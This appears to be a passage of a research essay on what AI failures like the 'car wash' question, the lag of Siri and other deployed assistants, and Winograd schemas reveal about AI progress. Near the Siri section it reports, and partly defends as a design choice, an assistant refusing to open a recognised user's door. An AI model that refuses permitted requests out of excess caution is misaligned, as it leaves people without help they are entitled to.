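STAR helped a lot without adding any facts, while the profile, which gave the model the car's location, helped only a little. Jo attributes this to STAR's Task line, which was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the text contains a Task line about the car, "drive" is the natural continuation. This explanation is plausible, but the match between Task lines and answers doesn't prove that one caused the other. The differences between 17, 19 and 20 are also small enough to be chance.

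The last three rows come from a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026). Jo placed the same framework inside InterviewMate's real prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The prompt instructed the model to play a job candidate, "lead with specifics" and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Jo thinks such instructions push the model to state its conclusion before doing the reasoning. In a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving.

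Jo tested only the short prompt and the long one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of particular instructions. Changing only the candidate's profile moved the score from 0 to 6. Jo also retracted the suggestion that the first study explained InterviewMate's success, because the program's original "drive" answer could not be reproduced. The result still matters to anyone who judges AI by an assistant, because the same model may answer differently without the company's standing instructions.

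### Varying the distance

The usual explanation for the mistake is that the question includes the distance but not the need for the car. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this salience bias, in which a conspicuous detail, such as "50 metres", outweighs an unstated requirement of the task.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested the explanation by changing the distance. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read off the exact probability of each answer. Their score was

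s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

so a positive score favours walking. They asked about the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same about going out for coffee, where distance ought to decide.

If the need for the car alone determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. If it were only one consideration among several, the score would fall with distance as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point. All seven models showed the second pattern. The car-wash and coffee curves had nearly the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount.

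At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car thus cut the odds in favour of walking from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1, a large reduction, but the model still favoured walking. For the car wash, it still favoured walking at 1 kilometre and first favoured driving at 2 kilometres. For coffee, it first favoured driving at 5 kilometres.

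Li and colleagues also asked about filling a tank at a nearby gas station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop. With six wordings of each of the three questions, six of the models together answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly, yet its car-wash score also fell with distance. It favoured walking only weakly even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9. The need for the car lowered its score by 2.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so it did far better without giving that need much more weight. In Wunderlich's test, which required written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B was right once in ten tries.

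Li and colleagues also replaced either the phrase about distance or the phrase about washing the car. Replacing the distance phrase moved every model toward driving, while replacing the car-washing phrase had smaller and inconsistent effects. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement words, so the researchers relied more on the distance curves. However, they scored the answers for those curves before the model could generate any reasoning, so the curves measure a model's initial answer, which further computation might correct.

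### Questions with the requirement removed

GPT-OSS-120B's result shows why a correct answer can be misleading. A model might say to drive to the car wash because the car has to be there to be washed, or because it tends to say "drive" whatever the errand. Asking whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card distinguishes between these explanations, because that errand doesn't require the car.

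Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair the edit changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on each answer. They then measured selectivity:

S = P(cautious option, requirement present) − P(cautious option, requirement absent)

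The cautious option, such as driving, is the one that satisfies the requirement. A model that always picks it gets every question with a requirement right, but its selectivity is zero. In July 2026 the researchers asked ten models each question seven times. Six of the ten appear here. In "car-wash type" questions, some object must be at the destination.

| Model | Cautious option when required | Car-wash type only | Cautious option when not required | Selectivity |
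|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | not given | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. All ten models more often applied a requirement that was absent than missed one that was present. Most of the missed requirements were of the car-wash type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to the car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

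Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. That conclusion fits GPT-5.4 but is too strong for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no mistakes on the 16 scenarios of this type. Some of that success may come from exposure to the viral question. In one Opper poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave a correct answer that mentioned the "AI car wash test" in its explanation. The original wording is now a poor test of any model that may have been exposed to discussion of it.

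### The salience-bias benchmark

SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark, contains 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out as stated, with an average of six irrelevant numbers in each. One is for the number of trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. Another gives a plan to study the day after tomorrow to raise the score on an exam that has already been marked. A model passes only if it points out the problem and declines to do the calculation.

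Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models passed fewer than 30% of items, and all twelve failed the same 207 items. Pass rates fell as the number of irrelevant numbers rose, as the salience explanation predicts, though items with more numbers may differ in other ways.

Wu and colleagues tried candidate items on four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rewrote those that were too easy and kept those that produced failures. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The scoring also combines two kinds of failure, raising no objection and pointing out the problem but doing the calculation anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model in Li and colleagues' test, came tenth of twelve here with 14.4%, but in another third of its responses it pointed out the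 problem early and then did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 passed only 27.1% of the items, yet it raised no objection in just 28.6%, the lowest share of any model, compared with 31.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Much of the gap between these two models' scores comes from what they do after identifying the problem.

### Larger and newer models

Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said the models that fail are typically smaller or have "thinking" switched off, so they generate little reasoning before they answer. The evidence on size is mixed. Li and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All four favoured walking to the car wash in every wording, and results did not steadily improve with size. In Wunderlich's test, the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right in all ten runs, while the larger,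 newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four of ten.

Some results support the point about thinking. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, while the non-reasoning version was never right. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice out of ten, so extra reasoning does not guarantee a correct answer. Jo ran the Sonnet 4.6 trials with extended thinking off, and Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning on their paired questions.

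Newer models usually do better, with exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only Claude model in Wunderlich's test that ever answered correctly. Jo's short STAR prompt worked 85% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and every time on Sonnet 4.6. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus improved from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT improved from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. But GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored lower on SaliTrap than the older DeepSeek R1.

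The newest models SaliTrap tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026, while its Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. The benchmark therefore includes models that were close to the frontier in summer 2026, but its results don't show what the best models could do that October. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" in another Opper poll, but a single answer is very little evidence.

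### Whether a better prompt reveals hidden ability

Wu and colleagues describe salience bias as a failure of elicitation. They argue that if one added sentence makes a model answer correctly, the model had the competence all along and the original prompt hid it. They took the cases in which four models had identified a problem but complied anyway, and asked separately whether the underlying action was possible. More than 90% of the new responses handled the problem correctly. This supports their argument less than it appears to, because the original responses in those cases had already identified the problem, and it is little evidence about the cases in which a model raised no objection.

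Their test of added instructions covers those cases better. When they told the models to check first whether the tools and conditions could do the job, the share of responses with no objection fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other results also suggest that the facts are available to the models. Sonnet 4.5 failed 20 times when given no instructions, and it corrected itself in 19 of those cases when asked how the car would get washed if the owner walked, although that question nearly gives the answer away. On CORE-100, adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised every model's score to at least 95%.

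Every SaliTrap request contains an impossibility, so an instruction that made a model object to everything would raise its score. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three general instructions on four models, using both versions of each pair. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model reliably improved selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps or resources, much as STAR's Task line does, raised it by 0.04. Telling the same model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable increased how often it chose the cautious option unnecessarily by 31 percentage points, and barely changed how often it chose that option when it was required.

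All 100 correct answers in Jo's trials mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so they were more than a reflex. But Jo did not ask a version in which walking was right, so the trials can't show whether STAR made the model better at judging when to drive or only more inclined to recommend driving.

The prompt experiments show that models often have the knowledge they need, but not that they can recognize when it matters. The car wash question mostly tests whether a model can recognize an unstated requirement, and a user who knows to add "check what has to be at the destination" has already recognized the requirement for the model. A general system would have to do this without being told, so the original failure shows a limitation even when a prompt can fix it.

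### A general weakness or a local one

The case for a general weakness rests mainly on the distance curves and the paired questions. In all seven open-weight models, a requirement that should have settled the answer only changed the probability of each answer. The same could happen wherever practical advice depends on something the user leaves out, such as whether a nearby pharmacy can fill a particular prescription. Jo connects the mistake to the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this problem in 1969, and it includes the difficulty of knowing which unstated facts are relevant to an action. Even models that rarely miss a requirement sometimes apply one that isn't there, so teaching them to say "drive" would not solve the problem.

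Most of the evidence that the mistake is limited to certain kinds of question comes from the same study. Li and colleagues also gave 14 models a broader set of everyday questions with hidden requirements. The models were right 61.5% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, and 81.7% to 93.3% of the time on the other four kinds of requirement. When the tempting detail was a low price at a shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six open-weight models chose correctly at every price. The requirement still only made the right choice more likely, but by enough to outweigh the low price. A user who sees a model fail the car wash question would be wrong to expect it to fail most questions with an unstated requirement.

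The local reading fits the missed requirements better, because the strongest models now miss very few in the paired test. Unnecessary caution is more widespread but fairly mild in those models. The five most selective have rates of 12% to 19%, compared with 10% for the human raters. SaliTrap shows that people can still write requests that strong models fail about half the time, which matters to anyone who relies on these models for advice.

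The car wash question is weak evidence about how far away general systems are. It does not reliably separate more capable systems from less capable ones, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered it correctly every time and GPT-5.2 never did. A paired test with fresh scenarios would be more informative.

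## What deployed assistants show about the best systems of their time

If assistants improved whenever the best AI systems did, people could follow AI progress by using the assistants on their phones. This would work even if assistants lagged behind the best systems, as long as the gap stayed steady. Siri has been part of the iPhone for nearly fifteen years, long enough to check whether the gap has stayed steady.

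### An IQ test for Siri

*Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) reports scores for search engines and assistants on the same scale as people. The scores are marks out of 100, unlike ordinary IQ scores, which average 100. In the 2016 results, Google scored highest of the seven machines listed, with 47.28, and Siri lowest, with 23.94. In 2014, a six-year-old had scored 55.5 and an eighteen-year-old 97. The researchers concluded that the machines had improved significantly in two years but still had gaps to close before they matched a six-year-old.

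Liu and Shi (2015), in *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model*, explain the original scoring. There are 15 sub-tests with four questions each. A correct answer earns 25 points, so the score on a sub-test, Fᵢ, runs from 0 to 100, and the total is

IQ = Σᵢ Fᵢ × Wᵢ

where Wᵢ is the weight of sub-test *i* and the weights add up to 100%. The researchers set the weights by the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts revises its estimates over several rounds. Six abilities that they group as innovation, including making associations, creating things and discovering laws, carry 65% of the weight. General knowledge, translation and calculation carry 15%, and the remaining 20% goes to taking in and giving out words, sounds and images. The machine's first answer had to be right and arrive within three minutes, and a question the testers could not enter earned nothing.

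Scores under these rules partly depend on the interface. The score sheets in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (2015) give the German search engine Fireball full marks for accepting and returning text, and zero on the other 13 sub-tests. The two text sub-tests have a weight of 3% each, so Fireball scored 6, as did 18 more of the 50 search engines in the 2014 test. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, would have scored zero by the same rules, because no one could have typed a question into it. Liu and colleagues graded AlphaGo on a separate scale from zero to six. They placed it in the third grade, two below people, because it followed rules set by humans and so could not be called creative.

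The comparison with people is also weak. Liu and Shi tested only three human subjects, although *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* has a table headed "Twenty Children". The 2016 results put new machine scores beside the old human ones, and the scoring seems to have changed since the people were tested. Each sub-test has four questions and the weights are whole percentages, so every total should be a multiple of 0.25. Google's 47.28 and Siri's 23.94 are not, although all the human scores are.

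Liu and colleagues drew one curve on which AI overtakes people and another on which it approaches them without ever passing, and proposed repeating the test to find out which was right. They did not predict when machines would catch up or anticipate where the change would come from. One of their sample questions asks for a story of under 200 words that uses "student", "dream" and two other key phrases. It belongs to the innovation sub-tests, on which the search engines of 2014 scored almost nothing. ChatGPT could write such a story when it came out in November 2022. It used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in June 2017, three months before the IQ paper appeared. Retesting Siri every year between the paper and ChatGPT's release would have given little warning of this change.

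### What Boris Katz expected in 2019

Knight (2019) interviewed Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose START system answered questions in ordinary English in the 1980s, for *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*. Katz was proud that everybody now carried something he had helped create, but he called the assistants "so incredibly stupid". He argued that people repeat themselves so much that a program can find the regularities by counting words and act as if it were intelligent. He said the ideas behind machine learning were 20 to 25 years old and would not lead to real understanding.

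Katz gave the example of a person packing with a robot's help. The person says that a book would not fit in the red box "because it is too small", or "because it is too big". Telling whether "it" means the box or the book requires knowing how objects fit into each other. Katz thought machines would need to learn more like babies do, by seeing and touching things while they hear about them, and he wanted AI research to borrow from developmental psychology and neuroscience.

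Katz was right that Siri and Alexa needed a new approach. Apple and Amazon both eventually adopted language models, an approach he had considered and set aside in the same interview. Knight had asked him about a language model that OpenAI had just announced, trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Katz found its output impressive and coherent over short stretches, but wasn't sure what anyone could learn from it. OpenAI later built ChatGPT from larger models of the same kind, tuned to follow instructions.

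So Katz misjudged the most advanced systems even though he looked beyond the assistants. Part of his diagnosis has held up better than his forecast. He said machines lacked intuitive physics and couldn't reason about cause and effect, and a model that recommends walking to the car wash makes roughly that kind of mistake. Developers also now train many models on images and sound as well as text, though not in the way a baby learns.

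### Siri from 2024 to 2026

Siri's recent history is close to a natural experiment, because Apple replaced the model while the brand and many customers' phones stayed the same. In June 2024 Apple promised a Siri that would draw on the user's personal information and take actions within and across apps. In March 2025 it admitted that this would take longer than it had thought (TidBITS, *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri*, 2025). The upgrade still had no date at Apple's developer conference that June, and Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at Forrester Research, called the silence about Siri "deafening" (Fortune, 2025).

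Mike Rockwell, who took over the Siri team in 2025, later explained the delay to journalists. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said his team had a first version working that year, which added tool calling to the original Siri. Apple didn't think it was good enough and rebuilt Siri from the ground up. TechRadar's *'We tore it to the ground'* (2026) expressed some doubt about this explanation, since a company with Apple's talent might have been expected to know from the start what a true AI assistant required. Rockwell was also promoting the new Siri when he gave this account. But if it is even roughly accurate, people who complained about Siri in the second half of 2025 were criticizing software that Apple had already improved on internally.

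In January 2026 Google and Apple announced in a joint statement that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple did not disclose the terms, but earlier reports had suggested about $1 billion a year (The Express Tribune, *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models*, 2026). Apple presented the result, Siri AI, in June. Fortune (2026) described an assistant that could keep up a conversation over several exchanges and had its own app, like ChatGPT. Apple released it to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, the date given earlier in Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Gizmodo noted that Apple still called it a beta and offered it only in English at first.

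Reviewers mostly agree that Siri AI is much better than the old Siri. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reports that the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed. Christoffel had long used Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages, because it had failed at other tasks. A reviewer for Techlicious asked the beta version to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. When Siri named two, for 7:33 and 7:36, the reviewer told it to turn those on as well, and it did. The old design, which matched each request to an intent, was poorly suited to words like "those" that refer to something earlier in the conversation.

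Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) compares how two versions of Apple's Siri, one from March 2018 and the first preview of Siri AI from June 2026, handled requests from a 2010 demonstration made before Apple bought the company. Apple's older Siri always had trouble with "near my office" in a request for a romantic Italian restaurant, while Siri AI handled it flawlessly. Asked "What's happening this weekend around here?", the 2018 version treated it as a question about the news. Siri AI listed the user's own appointments and added an event from a marketing email. It couldn't book a table but offered to phone the restaurant. The author thought Siri AI was better than any earlier version from Apple and almost as good as the 2010 demonstration. He was one person in Calgary trying a handful of requests, but he also found that Siri had changed little from 2018 until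 the June 2026 preview.

Siri fares less well in comparisons with other AI products. Federico Viticci, who reviews Apple's software for MacStories, tested the beta for a month. *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* (Viticci, 2026) reports that it was dramatically better at ordinary Siri tasks, including setting several timers in one command, but that the underlying models "feel like models from two years ago". His review of the released version, *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026), describes Apple's models as "vastly behind" the frontier on benchmarks, and he could not see Siri replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions.

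TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* compares Siri with ChatGPT's voice mode and gives Siri three out of five for conversation. Siri's advice about voice-cloning scams was accurate but came as one long block of text, and it found theatre tickets in the reviewer's email only after a second clue. According to BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Siri said a film was not playing at all, while Google's Gemini found it in a neighbouring city ten minutes away.

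*Apple's Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView*, which Tom's Guide published shortly after Apple released the home device in November 2026, describes several more failures. Asked on an Apple TV for scary films that were good for kids, Siri suggested "Poltergeist", "Alien" and "Seven". Google's and Amazon's devices suggested "Coraline" and "Hocus Pocus". A failure like this is almost no evidence of what the best systems can do, because ordinary products on sale the same week got it right. Anyone can easily try a rival product before drawing a conclusion about AI.

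An iPhone 15 Pro owner could have used the old Siri in early September 2026 and the new one later that month. The best AI systems had improved enormously while Siri barely changed, and Siri's sudden improvement in September reflected advances that other companies' customers had been using for years. A user who judged AI by Siri would have mistaken Apple's release schedule for the pace of AI progress, concluding in August that AI was stagnant or in October that it was suddenly accelerating.

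No one can say how much of Siri's improvement came from the model alone, because Apple also rebuilt the surrounding software and let Siri search the user's mail and messages. The reviews are also impressions rather than controlled tests. Separating the model's effect from the other changes matters less for the present question, since someone judging AI by Siri sees only the whole product.

### Voice mode, Alexa+ and free accounts

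ChatGPT's voice mode is a better example in one respect, because the stronger and weaker systems belonged to the same company. On 10 April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that many people probably did not realize how old its model was. Voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and he inferred that its model came from the era of GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 (Willison 2026). Chatbots can be wrong about their own training, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI moved voice mode to a newer model, GPT-Live, in July 2026.

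Willison was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy observed that OpenAI's voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" in videos on Instagram. At the same time, the most expensive version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could work for an hour to restructure an entire codebase, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A person who talked to ChatGPT and a programmer who paid for Codex could therefore give completely different but accurate descriptions of OpenAI's AI.

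Amazon upgraded its assistant much as Apple did, but earlier. CNBC reported in March 2025, as quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business, that Amazon had announced an upgraded Alexa the month before but had not yet released it. The upgrade, Alexa+, uses large language models in place of the old list of intents. By November 2026, Tom's Guide rated it above Siri AI. The reviewer's colleague had easily ordered a pizza through Uber Eats on an Amazon Echo Show, while Siri only offered to make a phone call.

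Price also separates users of the same product. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that just over 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay for it, or about one in eighteen. The most common use of chatbots among American adults is basic information search. Companies also keep some of their best systems from almost everyone. OpenAI first offered Sol as a preview to selected organizations, and Anthropic restricted Mythos, a more powerful relative of its Fable model, to a few trusted ones.

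Some of these gaps can be expressed in months.

| Product | Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri before the change | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Siri AI's release, September 2026 | nearly 4 years |
| Alexa before the change | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Alexa+'s announcement, February 2025 | at least 27 months |
| ChatGPT voice mode | GPT-4o's release, May 2024 | GPT-Live, July 2026 | about 26 months |
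| Siri AI | the models it resembles, from 2024 | reviews of July and autumn 2026 | about 2 years |

The figures that start from ChatGPT's release show how long a company took to adopt a technique its competitor was already selling. They slightly overstate the delay for Siri, because by early 2025 it could pass questions on to ChatGPT. The figure for voice mode is the age of the model, assuming Willison identified it correctly. The estimate for Siri AI is the least certain, since it rests on Viticci's impression and a similar one in TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Siri AI finalmente utile, ma resta indietro sugli agenti*, which judged that Apple had only just reached what AI assistants could do in 2024.

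Free accounts don't fit in the table, because a company can give free users a recent model but limit how many messages they send or how long the model reasons. The gap then comes from less computing time rather than an older model. Ordinary users can't measure the gap for a restricted model like Mythos.

The lag changes over time, so users can't correct for it by assuming it is always two years. Siri went from almost four years behind to about two in a single update, and voice mode fell further behind each month until OpenAI replaced the model. How much a lag matters also depends on how fast the best systems improved in the meantime. In the two years after GPT-4o came out, coding agents became able to do the hour-long jobs that Karpathy described.

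### Why products trail the frontier

A company that serves hundreds of millions of people has to watch the cost of each request. Spending one more cent a week on each of its 900 million users would cost OpenAI about $470 million a year, and most of those users don't pay for a subscription. People pay little for a better answer to a question about their weekend, but a business that buys a coding agent can pay for an hour of computation because the result may replace days of work.

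People also expect a spoken reply within a second or two, which limits how large a model the company can use and how long the model can reason. The new Siri shows how a more capable model can make a product worse at tasks it already handled. SlashGear's *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)*, written nearly two months after the release, reports that simple commands took at least twice as long as before and that "lights off" could take 20 seconds on Apple Watch. Financial Express' *I tried the new Siri AI on my iPhone and MacBook* (2026) found the opposite, with alarms and settings changing instantly and without using a server.

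The two reviews may differ partly because the reviewers used different hardware. Financial Express used an iPhone Air, one of the models that can run the larger of Apple's two on-device models, and SlashGear found Siri slower on a poor connection. But SlashGear has better evidence on whether Siri depends on Apple's servers, because its reviewer tried dozens of commands in airplane mode and none worked. The 20-second delay in turning off a user's lights came from replacing a simple command list with a language model and a trip to Apple's servers, though the user might reasonably think that Siri had become less intelligent.

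Privacy adds to these limits. In a joint statement with Google, Apple committed to running its AI features on its own devices and its Private Cloud Compute servers. A phone can hold only a small model, and an assistant that reads people's messages can't send everything to whichever company has the best model.

An assistant that can act can do more harm by mistake than a chatbot that names the wrong film. It might message the wrong person or open a door to a stranger, and its maker would be responsible for the harm. Tom's Guide mentions a review by Joanna Stern in which Siri refused to open her front door although it had recognized her face. A reviewer counts that as a failure, but a company might choose a system that refuses too often over one that occasionally lets the wrong person in. Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT* reports that Apple seems to prefer predictable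 behaviour to independence. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, told TIME magazine in October 2026 that the company makes the things where it can "really bring differentiation", and he was content to rely on Google's technology for the model.

A product's abilities also depend on what it is connected to. The new Siri can interpret a request for a restaurant table but has no way to book one. Connections can also let a weaker model do things a stronger one cannot. Viticci points out that Siri is built into the phone, has a store of personal information and can operate the apps people already use. Siri can therefore find a message or change a setting when a much more capable chatbot has no access to either.

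The law can also hold a product back. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the delay on the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to open themselves to competitors. Apple says regulators rejected its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. It therefore planned to launch Siri AI in the EU on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset but not on the iPhone or iPad. Whoever was to blame for the dispute, a customer in the EU could have a newer assistant on her laptop than on her phone.

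### Why coding improved faster

None of this fully explains why models themselves improved more at some things than at others. Karpathy gave two reasons in the post that Willison quotes. One is that programming tasks come with explicit rewards that a computer can verify. That suits reinforcement learning, the part of training that favours outputs which score well. A developer can write automatic tests that a program either passes or fails, so the model can train on a very large number of problems without anyone reading the results. Checking automatically whether a letter is well written is much harder.

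His other reason is that businesses pay more for coding than consumers pay for conversation, so the companies assign the largest part of their teams to coding.

These reasons have different implications for general AI. If performance on everyday queries lags mainly because companies neglect them, the gap could close quickly once someone spends the money. If it lags because nobody can score the answers, rapid progress in coding is weaker evidence about progress elsewhere, and an optimist who extrapolates from Codex to all intellectual work is making a mistake similar to the Siri user's. Karpathy doesn't say how much of the gap each reason explains.

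He also exaggerates the difference between the subjects by comparing an old voice model with the newest coding model. Some of the fumbling would have disappeared if OpenAI had used a current model for both. Some everyday tasks also have clear answers. Checking whether an alarm is set for an hour before the first meeting is as easy as checking whether a program runs, provided someone builds a practice environment with calendars and alarms. It is harder to check whether a film is frightening but suitable for a seven-year-old, since parents disagree.

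### What slow products do show

The assistants still provide evidence of how long it takes to turn a capability into something people can depend on. Apple had a version of the new Siri working in 2025 but didn't release one until September 2026, and still called it a beta nearly two months later. Amazon announced its new Alexa more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The CNBC report quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business said that every consumer voice assistant had struggled with wrong answers and with automating tasks. These companies have money, engineers and strong reasons to hurry, so indifference can't explain all of the delay.

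Some of the difficulty arises because errors compound across steps. If a request takes five steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole request only 77% of the time. That is good enough for a demonstration but would irritate someone who relied on it every day. To complete 95% of such requests, the system has to get each step right about 99% of the time, which means making about a fifth as many errors. The reviews are consistent with a product that has made only part of that improvement. Tom's Guide found that Siri worked seamlessly when asked to find well-rated, affordable lunch places near Bryant Park and draft a message with each one's address and best dish. In Stern's review, Siri stumbled on household tasks with several steps.

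How much weight to give deployed assistants as evidence depends on what is being forecast. The record of products may be a better guide than the record of models to when AI will change ordinary office work, because a model can't do much with a company's files until someone connects it to them. For forecasting when a general system will first exist, only delays caused by the models' own limitations matter. These include unreliability over many steps, since a general system would have to notice and correct its own mistakes, but not the lack of an agreement with a restaurant-booking service.

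A sceptic could answer that the distinction is too generous, because writing the connections between a model and an app, testing them and finding out why they fail is itself intellectual work that a general system ought to be able to do. If the models of 2024 and 2025 had been close to general, they might have helped Apple finish Siri sooner. This is some evidence against the claim that those models were already general, but weaker evidence about the next ten years. Only eight months passed between the Gemini announcement and the release, and part of any such period goes on negotiations, approvals and waiting for beta testers to find faults, which a more capable model would not necessarily shorten.

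## What became of failures once called fundamental

People often predict that an AI failure will last because the machine lacks something fundamental, such as common sense, understanding, or a model of the world, that more engineering of the same kind won't supply. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check.

### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs to test a machine's common sense. He named them Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. To tell which object is meant, a reader seems to need to know something about how objects fit into containers, as in Boris Katz's example of the book and the red box. The test uses one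 sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, is right half the time. In most studies people are right more than 90% of the time.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell the history of the test, which two of them had helped develop. At its only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on hand-entered knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Oren Etzioni, a leading AI researcher, joked that if AI can't tell what "it" refers to, it is hard to believe AI will take over the world (*Quanta Magazine*, 2021).

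The test also came up when Yudkowsky asked a conference panel what no one would achieve within two years. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* quotes a panellist who was "quite confident" that scores would not reach 80 or 90%, "regardless of the techniques people use". Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that a year remained, so the deadline fell in late 2018 or soon after. The panellist was right, as the best 2018 score that Kocijan and colleagues list on the standard set of 273 sentences is 63.7%. But the record rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November, about a year after the deadline, so the correct forecast was not a sign of a deep barrier.

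Researchers replaced "it" with each noun in turn and took the version to which the language model gave a higher probability as its answer. The successful systems did not reason about containers in any way the designers had planned. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, scored about 71% with this substitution method. RoBERTa, another language model, set the record of 90.1% after extra training on about 44,000 similar crowdsourced sentences.

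Researchers built *WinoGrande* (2019) as a harder test because they suspected that scores near 90% on earlier tests overstated machines' common sense. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn't have the common sense to understand human language* reported their work and called the missing understanding a "fundamental challenge" for general AI. By 2021 a model had scored 91.3% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people.

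### Whether the scores showed common sense

Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student could crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he set the May 2019 record. Kocijan and colleagues had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" means, because people do. They concede that the critics were right.

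In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether RoBERTa relied on shortcuts. They deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A person could only guess, but the model was right 61% of the time. Given only the clause containing the pronoun, it was right 65% of the time. Some of the sentences must therefore contain clues that the designers had not noticed.

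They also gave credit only when the model got both sentences of a pair right, which cut its score from 89.7% to 79.4% and the chance level from 50% to 25%. Those two scores match 28 mistakes in 136 pairs, each in a different pair. So in about a fifth of the pairs, the model chose the same noun both times, as if the changed word made no difference.

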